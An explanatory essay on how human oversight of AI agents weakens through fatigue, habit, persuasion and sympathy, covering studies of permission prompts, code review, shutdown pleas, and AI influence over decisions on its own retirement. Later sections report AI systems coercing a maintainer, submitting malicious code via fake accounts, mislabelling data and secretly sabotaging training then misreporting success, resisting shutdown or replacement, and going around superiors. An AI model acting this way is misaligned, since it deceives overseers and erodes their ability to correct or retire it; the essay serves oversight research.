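Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous permission request by replacing the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. This resembles a seeded trial, except that the testers were not working on their own projects. Overall, 13.6% of testers refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

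The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting her company's systems might refuse more often. The fall from 17% to 5% may be due partly to fatigue and partly to who reached a fiftieth request, since people who click quickly may be more likely to get that far and may have been less careful from the start. The fall happened within a single session, so it is evidence about tiredness and habit more than about trust built over months.

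Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check called auto mode, so it had an interest in showing the weaknesses of manual review. The check, itself an AI model, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did equally well late in a session.

The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, when the checker also saw those explanations and the output of the agent's tools, it was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The engineer, by contrast, reads the agent's explanation and skips the logs. The automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's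 actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. This suggests that manual approval declines with experience, but it is only one form of oversight.

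But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of its turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic thinks users had switched from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would fit the idea that people learn where a system fails.

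Other factors could explain some of the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default setting required approval for every action, and some users may simply have learned how to turn it off. Users who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

It's also unclear how many interruptions prevented harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't mean people caught nearly twice as many dangerous actions.

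On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This is useful when the agent stops at the right moments, but someone who gets used to its questions might take a lack of questions as a sign that nothing is wrong. The engineer in the invented example could make this mistake, because the agent never asked about the disabled monitor.

Checking less can also be the right response to a better tool. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

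### Seven months of code review

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied people who review AI agents' work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent proposes a change, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for revisions or just comment. The data cover 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent proposals.

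| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Not everyone followed the trend. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later reviews and found that 52% of people had become more approving, 28% had become less approving, and 20% had not changed.

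Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient overall. In the same projects, approval of agents' proposals rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while approval of human programmers' proposals fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June. The agents' proposals did not get shorter either, so they were probably not much easier to review. But the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

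Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the pattern better than earned trust does, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A reviewer who wants changes has to explain them, while one who approves may have nothing to add. Suppose reviewers always write 0.4 comments when they approve and 1.2 when they don't. The rise in approvals alone would then reduce the average from

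$$0.279 \times 0.4 + 0.721 \times 1.2 \approx 0.98$$

to

$$0.424 \times 0.4 + 0.576 \times 1.2 \approx 0.86$$

That is a fall of 12%, about half of the 22% that Yu and colleagues found, without anyone reading less carefully.

The time reviewers took doesn't settle the question either. The median delay between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that was probably time in a queue. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, inspecting long runs of approvals a second time, and showing each reviewer how their approval rate has changed alongside defects found later. The defect records would be especially useful because they could show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

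### Four weeks with a chatbot

Records from real work can't easily separate the effect of repeated use from the habits of people who choose to use a system a lot. A longer experiment can, if researchers control how much each person uses the system. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, that concerned companionship rather than work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

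The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of condition, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have wanted to use the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there was also no comparison group that spent the four weeks without one.

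Participants who trusted the chatbot more also reported more emotional dependence on it. The researchers measured both at the end, so either could have led to the other. Emotional dependence might make an engineer less willing to doubt the AI agent she oversees, but the trial didn't test whether dependent users checked the chatbot's claims less or made worse decisions.

A similar trial for overseers would need to vary how much they use the AI system. A company could randomly assign some engineers to work with an agent every day and others once a week, then ask both groups to review the same faulty cases after three months. If the daily users missed more faults, repeated use would be the likely reason.

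### How long persuasion lasts

Whether the effects of conversations add up over months of use also depends on how quickly each effect fades. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), British adults discussed political issues with a model for nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. The effects also faded in the earlier experiments on in-state tuition and British policy.

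Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found a more lasting effect. According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large at least two months later. The difference may arise because people keep hearing both sides of a political issue, whereas few go on hearing arguments for a theory they have begun to doubt. The engineer's belief that the test environment was faulty also concerns a matter of fact, so it might outlast a political opinion. But the model in this experiment argued against conspiracy theories, and a false belief might not last as well once she came across evidence against it.

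None of these experiments had an AI argue for the same conclusion week after week, as a workplace agent could. If each conversation adds an effect $e$, and a share $r$ of the accumulated effect remains by the time of the next one, the total eventually levels off at

$$\frac{e}{1-r}$$

With a 10-point effect once a month and 40% remaining, the total levels off at about 17 points. Now suppose an agent has a much smaller effect, one point, but has it every day. If the effect fades at the same monthly rate, about 97% remains from one day to the next, and the total approaches 33 points:

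$$r = 0.4^{1/30} \approx 0.97, \qquad \frac{1}{1-0.97} \approx 33$$

So the fading of persuasion protects an overseer much less if the agent can persuade her again. The calculation assumes that every repetition works as well as the first, which may well be false. The fiftieth reassurance about the test environment might add nothing, or might start to annoy her.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026) looked at repetition more directly. The study recruited 120 people, with an average age of about 29, through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. Each person completed 12 tasks in about 40 minutes. Some of the AI responses were neutral, and others used authority, urgency, the supposed views of the majority or an appeal to the common good. The researchers measured the effects immediately, after a day and after a week.

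Appeals to authority had the most persistent effect. After a week, they scored 0.61 on a 0-to-1 persistence index, compared with 0.32 for neutral responses. People who had three or more manipulative interactions returned to normal behaviour 28% more slowly.

These figures are hard to interpret. The index comes from a mathematical model of how influence spreads and fades, not a count of decisions, and even neutral responses scored well above zero. The statistics also imply that every participant saw all four kinds of manipulation, so it is difficult to attribute anything a person did a week later to just one kind, or to see who had fewer than three manipulative interactions. The repetition also took place within 40 minutes. The study gives some reason to suspect that manipulation has cumulative effects, but the 28% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of seven months with an agent.

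### A million and a half conversations

A developer can also look for signs of harmful influence in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

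About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. This was usually because the AI enthusiastically agreed with something the user already believed, and rarely because it made something up. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential became more common. The researchers could not follow individual users from one conversation to the next, so they cannot tell whether people grew more dependent on the AI. Users may instead have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

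Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those with signs that they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. People apparently marked the AI down for harm they had noticed. If the engineer's company relies on her ratings to tell whether the agent has misled her, it will have difficulty detecting cases she hasn't noticed.

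The low rate for software is only slightly reassuring about oversight, because the method screened out purely technical uses at the start and counted handing a technical task to the AI as harmless. The models that classified the conversations also had only the transcripts. If they had been given the agent's two-page account of the eight failures, they would have had no logs to check it against and could easily have classified it as accurate information.

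## Decisions about the AI's own correction, release or retirement

An engineer who reviews a colleague's code can usually get information about it from someone else. When she reviews an AI agent, the agent is often the main source of information about itself, because it may have written the code, run the tests and summarised the results. She may also feel sympathy for the agent, especially after months of working with it, which is rarely a problem when a company replaces other software.

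Suppose the engineer's company finds out about the disabled monitor, and she has to recommend either keeping the agent or replacing it. She puts the chance of a serious incident in the next year at 5% and the cost at $10 million. Replacing the agent would take three months and cost $100,000 a month. But she asks the agent for an estimate, because it knows the code best, and its answer is six months:

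$$\text{keep: } 0.05 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

$$\text{replace (true): } 3 \times 100{,}000 = 300{,}000 \qquad \text{replace (agent's estimate): } 6 \times 100{,}000 = 600{,}000$$

She keeps the agent, although it never argued to be kept. The estimate could be an honest mistake, and she could not easily tell whether it was.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that shutting down a dangerous AI requires people to judge well when to do it and then act on that judgment. Neither is certain, partly because people may want to keep the system's benefits. The agent's wrong estimate affects the engineer's judgment, while sympathy could stop her from acting even if she judges correctly. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, treats the problem with judgment as the more important one for the law, because an AI system can manipulate the evidence behind any decision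 to stop it.

### A robot that asked to stay on

The closest experiment is older than today's chatbots. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot that a researcher secretly controlled from another room. The participants planned a week of activities with the robot and answered its questions about their preferences. At the end, a voice on the loudspeakers told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, chosen at random, the robot then begged them not to and said it was scared.

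When the robot stayed silent, 41 of 42 people tried to switch it off. When it objected, 13 of 43 left it on:

$$\frac{13}{43} - \frac{1}{42} \approx 0.30 - 0.02 = 0.28$$

This 28-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The odds ratio is large (about 18), but 70% of people still switched off the objecting robot.

They took longer to do it, at 10.0 seconds on average compared with 4.7. Most of the extra delay came from people whose robot had been businesslike until then. They waited 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 for people whose robot had told jokes and talked about its birthday. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that people found a sudden display of fear harder to make sense of from a robot that had seemed like a machine. A coding agent is businesslike too, so an emotional message from it might surprise the engineer more than one from a chatty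 companion. But waiting times varied a great deal among people with the businesslike robot, and a few very slow people could have raised the average.

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Some gave other reasons, such as curiosity about what it would do next or fear of pressing the wrong thing. They lost nothing by leaving it on, because the robot was harmless and switching it off was optional. The engineer would have a reason to switch her agent off, and would have to explain herself to her company if she left it on. The 28 points are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect on her would be, though they do show that a plea can change what people do as well as how they feel.

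An AI might not need to plead to make people reluctant to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people hesitated three times as long before switching off a robot that had made intelligent or agreeable suggestions during a game. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm that seemed to follow their work, and then turned it off. Most students described the arm as if it had died when all its motors cut out at once, as they normally would, but most said it had gone to sleep when it first folded slowly inwards. So a company has some control, through how it designs the shutdown, over whether retiring a system distresses its staff.

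Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment in which a language model tries to influence a real overseer's decision about that model. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, September 2026) proposed experiments on people as a next step. In the somewhat similar *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and rated how its reply made them feel. But ending a conversation is a much smaller step than retiring a system.

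### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about people comes from a few real cases. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Google had asked him to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language, so he had a small part in overseeing it. During their conversations, LaMDA wrote that it was deeply afraid of being turned off.

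Lemoine shared his evidence with Google's executives in April and argued that the company should get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. That would have given the system some control over its own correction. Google had ethicists and engineers review his claims, and they found that the evidence did not support them. After he took the matter outside the company, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. The following year, it launched Bard, a chatbot built on a version of LaMDA.

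LaMDA's messages therefore contributed to one tester's change of mind but didn't stop the release. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because some of Lemoine's questions invited the answers he got. One assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and Google said that LaMDA tended to follow a user's lead. Lemoine also said that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist, so another tester could have read the same messages without being persuaded.

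His divergence is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed test for sentience and so no agreed better-informed judgment to compare with his. It is easier to judge whether the transcripts were good evidence. A model trained on human writing can produce sentences about fearing death whether or not it feels anything, so those sentences alone should have changed his view very little.

Google was protected in this case because one tester's belief did not decide the matter. Lemoine's claims were judged by reviewers who had not spent months talking with LaMDA. This protection would have been weaker if Lemoine had kept his belief to himself and softened his test reports, because the reviewers would have had no claims to judge.

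### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's executives did change a decision about retiring a model, but the pressure came from users. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. In late January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users campaigned again, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

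The campaign seems to have delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. The model's warmth was one reason people wanted it back, so it influenced the decision indirectly, through the attachment it had created. There is no good evidence that the model intended this or started the campaign. OpenAI had trained it to be pleasant to talk to, and an update in April 2025 had already taken that too far.

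Users had reasons besides attachment to want GPT-4o back. Some relied on it for creative writing or had built their work around it, and a fault on launch day made GPT-5 perform worse than it should have. A company might restore a familiar product for those reasons even if nobody loved it. With more time to think, OpenAI's executives might have decided against removing the model overnight. If so, the protest brought them closer to their better-informed judgment.

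OpenAI also had reasons to retire GPT-4o sooner. By early 2026, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. The users most attached to the model were the most likely to campaign to keep it, and they may also have been among those most at risk from it. If so, a company that counts messages of support would hear least from the people with the best reasons to want the model retired.

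OpenAI justified the final retirement partly by reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because only paying customers could choose it. If one user in 20 was paying, the share among those with a choice was

$$\frac{0.1\%}{5\%} = 2\%$$

This is still small, and the newer models had gained some of the warmth that people missed. Before resisting the second campaign, the institution had given notice, offered a substitute and collected figures on use, none of which it had done properly the first time. Any of these could explain why it resisted this time, as could the lawsuits or the smaller number of people still using the model.

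### Two maintainers who refused

In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions and had set that task aside for newcomers. The agent, which had looked through his past work, then published an article accusing him by name of prejudice and insecurity. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

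The attempt failed, since Shambaugh and the other maintainers kept the proposal closed, but Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology, and its anonymous operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared.

Shambaugh was deciding about some code and the project's rules for AI contributors, not whether the agent should keep running. A public attack can also affect decisions that nobody connects with it. For example, another volunteer who has read about the case might accept an agent's proposal to avoid similar trouble.

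The second maintainer encountered Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s July test. The model submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the maintainer recognised the problem and refused. A member of the public also became suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment where it could do no damage.

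AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The rate in ordinary use may differ, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and errors in the instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra carries out similar attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models.

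AISI was also overseeing the model, and it learned of the incident when its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. It stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, then tightened its controls on internet access. The model could not have persuaded a traffic alarm to ignore the activity, so the alarm was a more dependable safeguard than the maintainer's refusal. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on human vigilance.

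### Attempts with no human on the other side

Both maintainers resisted, so these two cases are better evidence that models attempt manipulation than that it works. Researchers can study such attempts in simulation with far fewer resources, as long as they don't treat a model's willingness to manipulate as evidence that it can persuade people.

In February 2026 Kowal and colleagues reported how often recent models refused when instructed to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control. Earlier models had almost never refused, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of the time and complied otherwise. This measures whether a model follows such instructions, not whether it would raise the subject itself or persuade anyone. Some of the compliance may also be harmless, because a student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask for the case against human control.

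Other simulations gave the models a stake in the result. In *SurvAIval* (2026), agents labelled transcripts to train a deception detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the labelling agent, compared with 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. The engineer's agent had a similar stake when it summarised its own failed tests.

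Self-interest doesn't explain all such behaviour. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of cases, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. In another scenario, agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary tool (64%) as when it threatened the agent itself (51%). Across all the episodes with self-preserving behaviour, agents cited their own fate in 37%, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. An overseer who hears an agent object to its removal should therefore check whether the objection is true before dismissing it as self-serving.

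Some apparent resistance to shutdown is confusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses tests in which models avoided shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind researchers found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. This second result is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive.

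Lynch and colleagues tested whether models would label other models' behaviour honestly when the label had consequences. Each transcript showed a model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train the refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequences, the rate fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of the labels reduced the 85.6% rate to 6.7%, though mostly because the model then declined to give a usable label.

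The researchers chose transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary grading. The comparison is still useful to the engineer's company, which could ask an AI reviewer what happened in each of the eight failed tests without mentioning that the answer will decide whether the agent stays.

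Specific questions also helped in a simulated research project. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run that it believed would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. It secretly replaced some of the training data with zeros and reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 simulations, while ten of the other eleven models never did. The engineer could ask her agent much the same questions about the monitor. But an AI played the project lead, so the simulation doesn't show how often a human lead would think to ask them.

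The simulation closest to persuasion took place in a fictional version of Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Its superiors told it to drop the matter when it raised concerns, and the system blocked its attempt to email outside auditors. It then turned to a frightened junior employee. It gave her the evidence, kept her informed about how outsiders were relying on the result, and assured her that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. She eventually posted a question that the model had helped her word in a channel shared with other companies.

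An AI also played the employee, so her decision is not evidence that a real employee would have agreed. It is also unclear how much of this was manipulation, since the model's central claim was true within the story and the model warned her about the risks. Lynch and colleagues were worried because the model kept steering her towards an act it had no authority to carry out itself.

The researchers searched deliberately for failures like these and adjusted the scenarios as they went, so the rates would be misleading as estimates of everyday behaviour. Good results are also uncertain, because a model that misbehaved in 14% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 runs ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$).

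### Which cases reach the public

Lemoine's case shows that a chatbot can contribute to a tester's belief that it deserves protection, and GPT-4o's case shows that attachment to a model can help delay its retirement. More cases like these would not show how often such effects occur unless someone also counted the decisions in which they didn't.

Public cases are also unusual in a particular way, because each involved someone who protested or refused openly. Imagine 1,000 decisions in which an AI system influenced an overseer. In ten of them the overseer campaigns for the system, and in the other 990 she quietly approves a release or puts off a correction. If journalists hear about half of the campaigns and one in a thousand of the quiet approvals, the number of cases they report is about

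$$10 \times 0.5 + 990 \times 0.001 \approx 5 + 1 = 6$$

Five of the six reported cases would be campaigns, although campaigns make up only 1% of the total. A reader might wrongly conclude from these reports that AI influence on overseers is rare and easy to spot. It would be just as easy to make the opposite error and infer quiet approvals that never happened, because a world with the same ten campaigns and no quiet approvals would produce about five reports, almost as many.

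A company could do better by listing every proposal in the past year to correct, restrict or retire a system, including those it postponed, and recording who supplied the evidence for each. If it postponed 40% of the proposals where the system under review had supplied most of the evidence, but only 15% of the others, it would have a reason to look more closely. The difference wouldn't prove manipulation, since companies probably rely most on a system's own account when the system is complicated, and complicated systems take longer to replace.

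### Sympathy with good reasons

People can believe that AI systems may have interests that matter morally without any AI having manipulated them. They may have read the arguments about consciousness and concluded that the risk of causing suffering is too large to ignore. If an engineer raises this concern before her company retires an agent, that is not evidence that she has been manipulated. A company that treated it as evidence would be dismissing an argument because of who might benefit from it.

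She could test her reasons by asking whether she would feel the same about an equally capable system that had never mentioned its feelings. The participants who spared Horstmann's robot because it said it was afraid would probably have failed this test, since they were responding to a plea written by a researcher, who was operating the robot from another room. Someone who worries about all systems of a certain complexity would pass, because that concern doesn't depend on what a system says about itself.

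Companies can also make the choice less stark. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, without promising to act on those preferences. Retiring a model whose weights are kept is closer to switching off Horstmann's robot than to destroying it, so an overseer who is unsure about the model's welfare has less reason to delay a retirement that safety requires.

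The interviews let a model comment on its own retirement to the people carrying it out. To hear the model's preferences without letting them affect its view of the risks, a company could have overseers record their safety judgment before reading the interview. The overseers could still honour a request, such as keeping a copy of the model or giving its users more notice, but anyone who changed the safety judgment after reading the interview would have to explain why.
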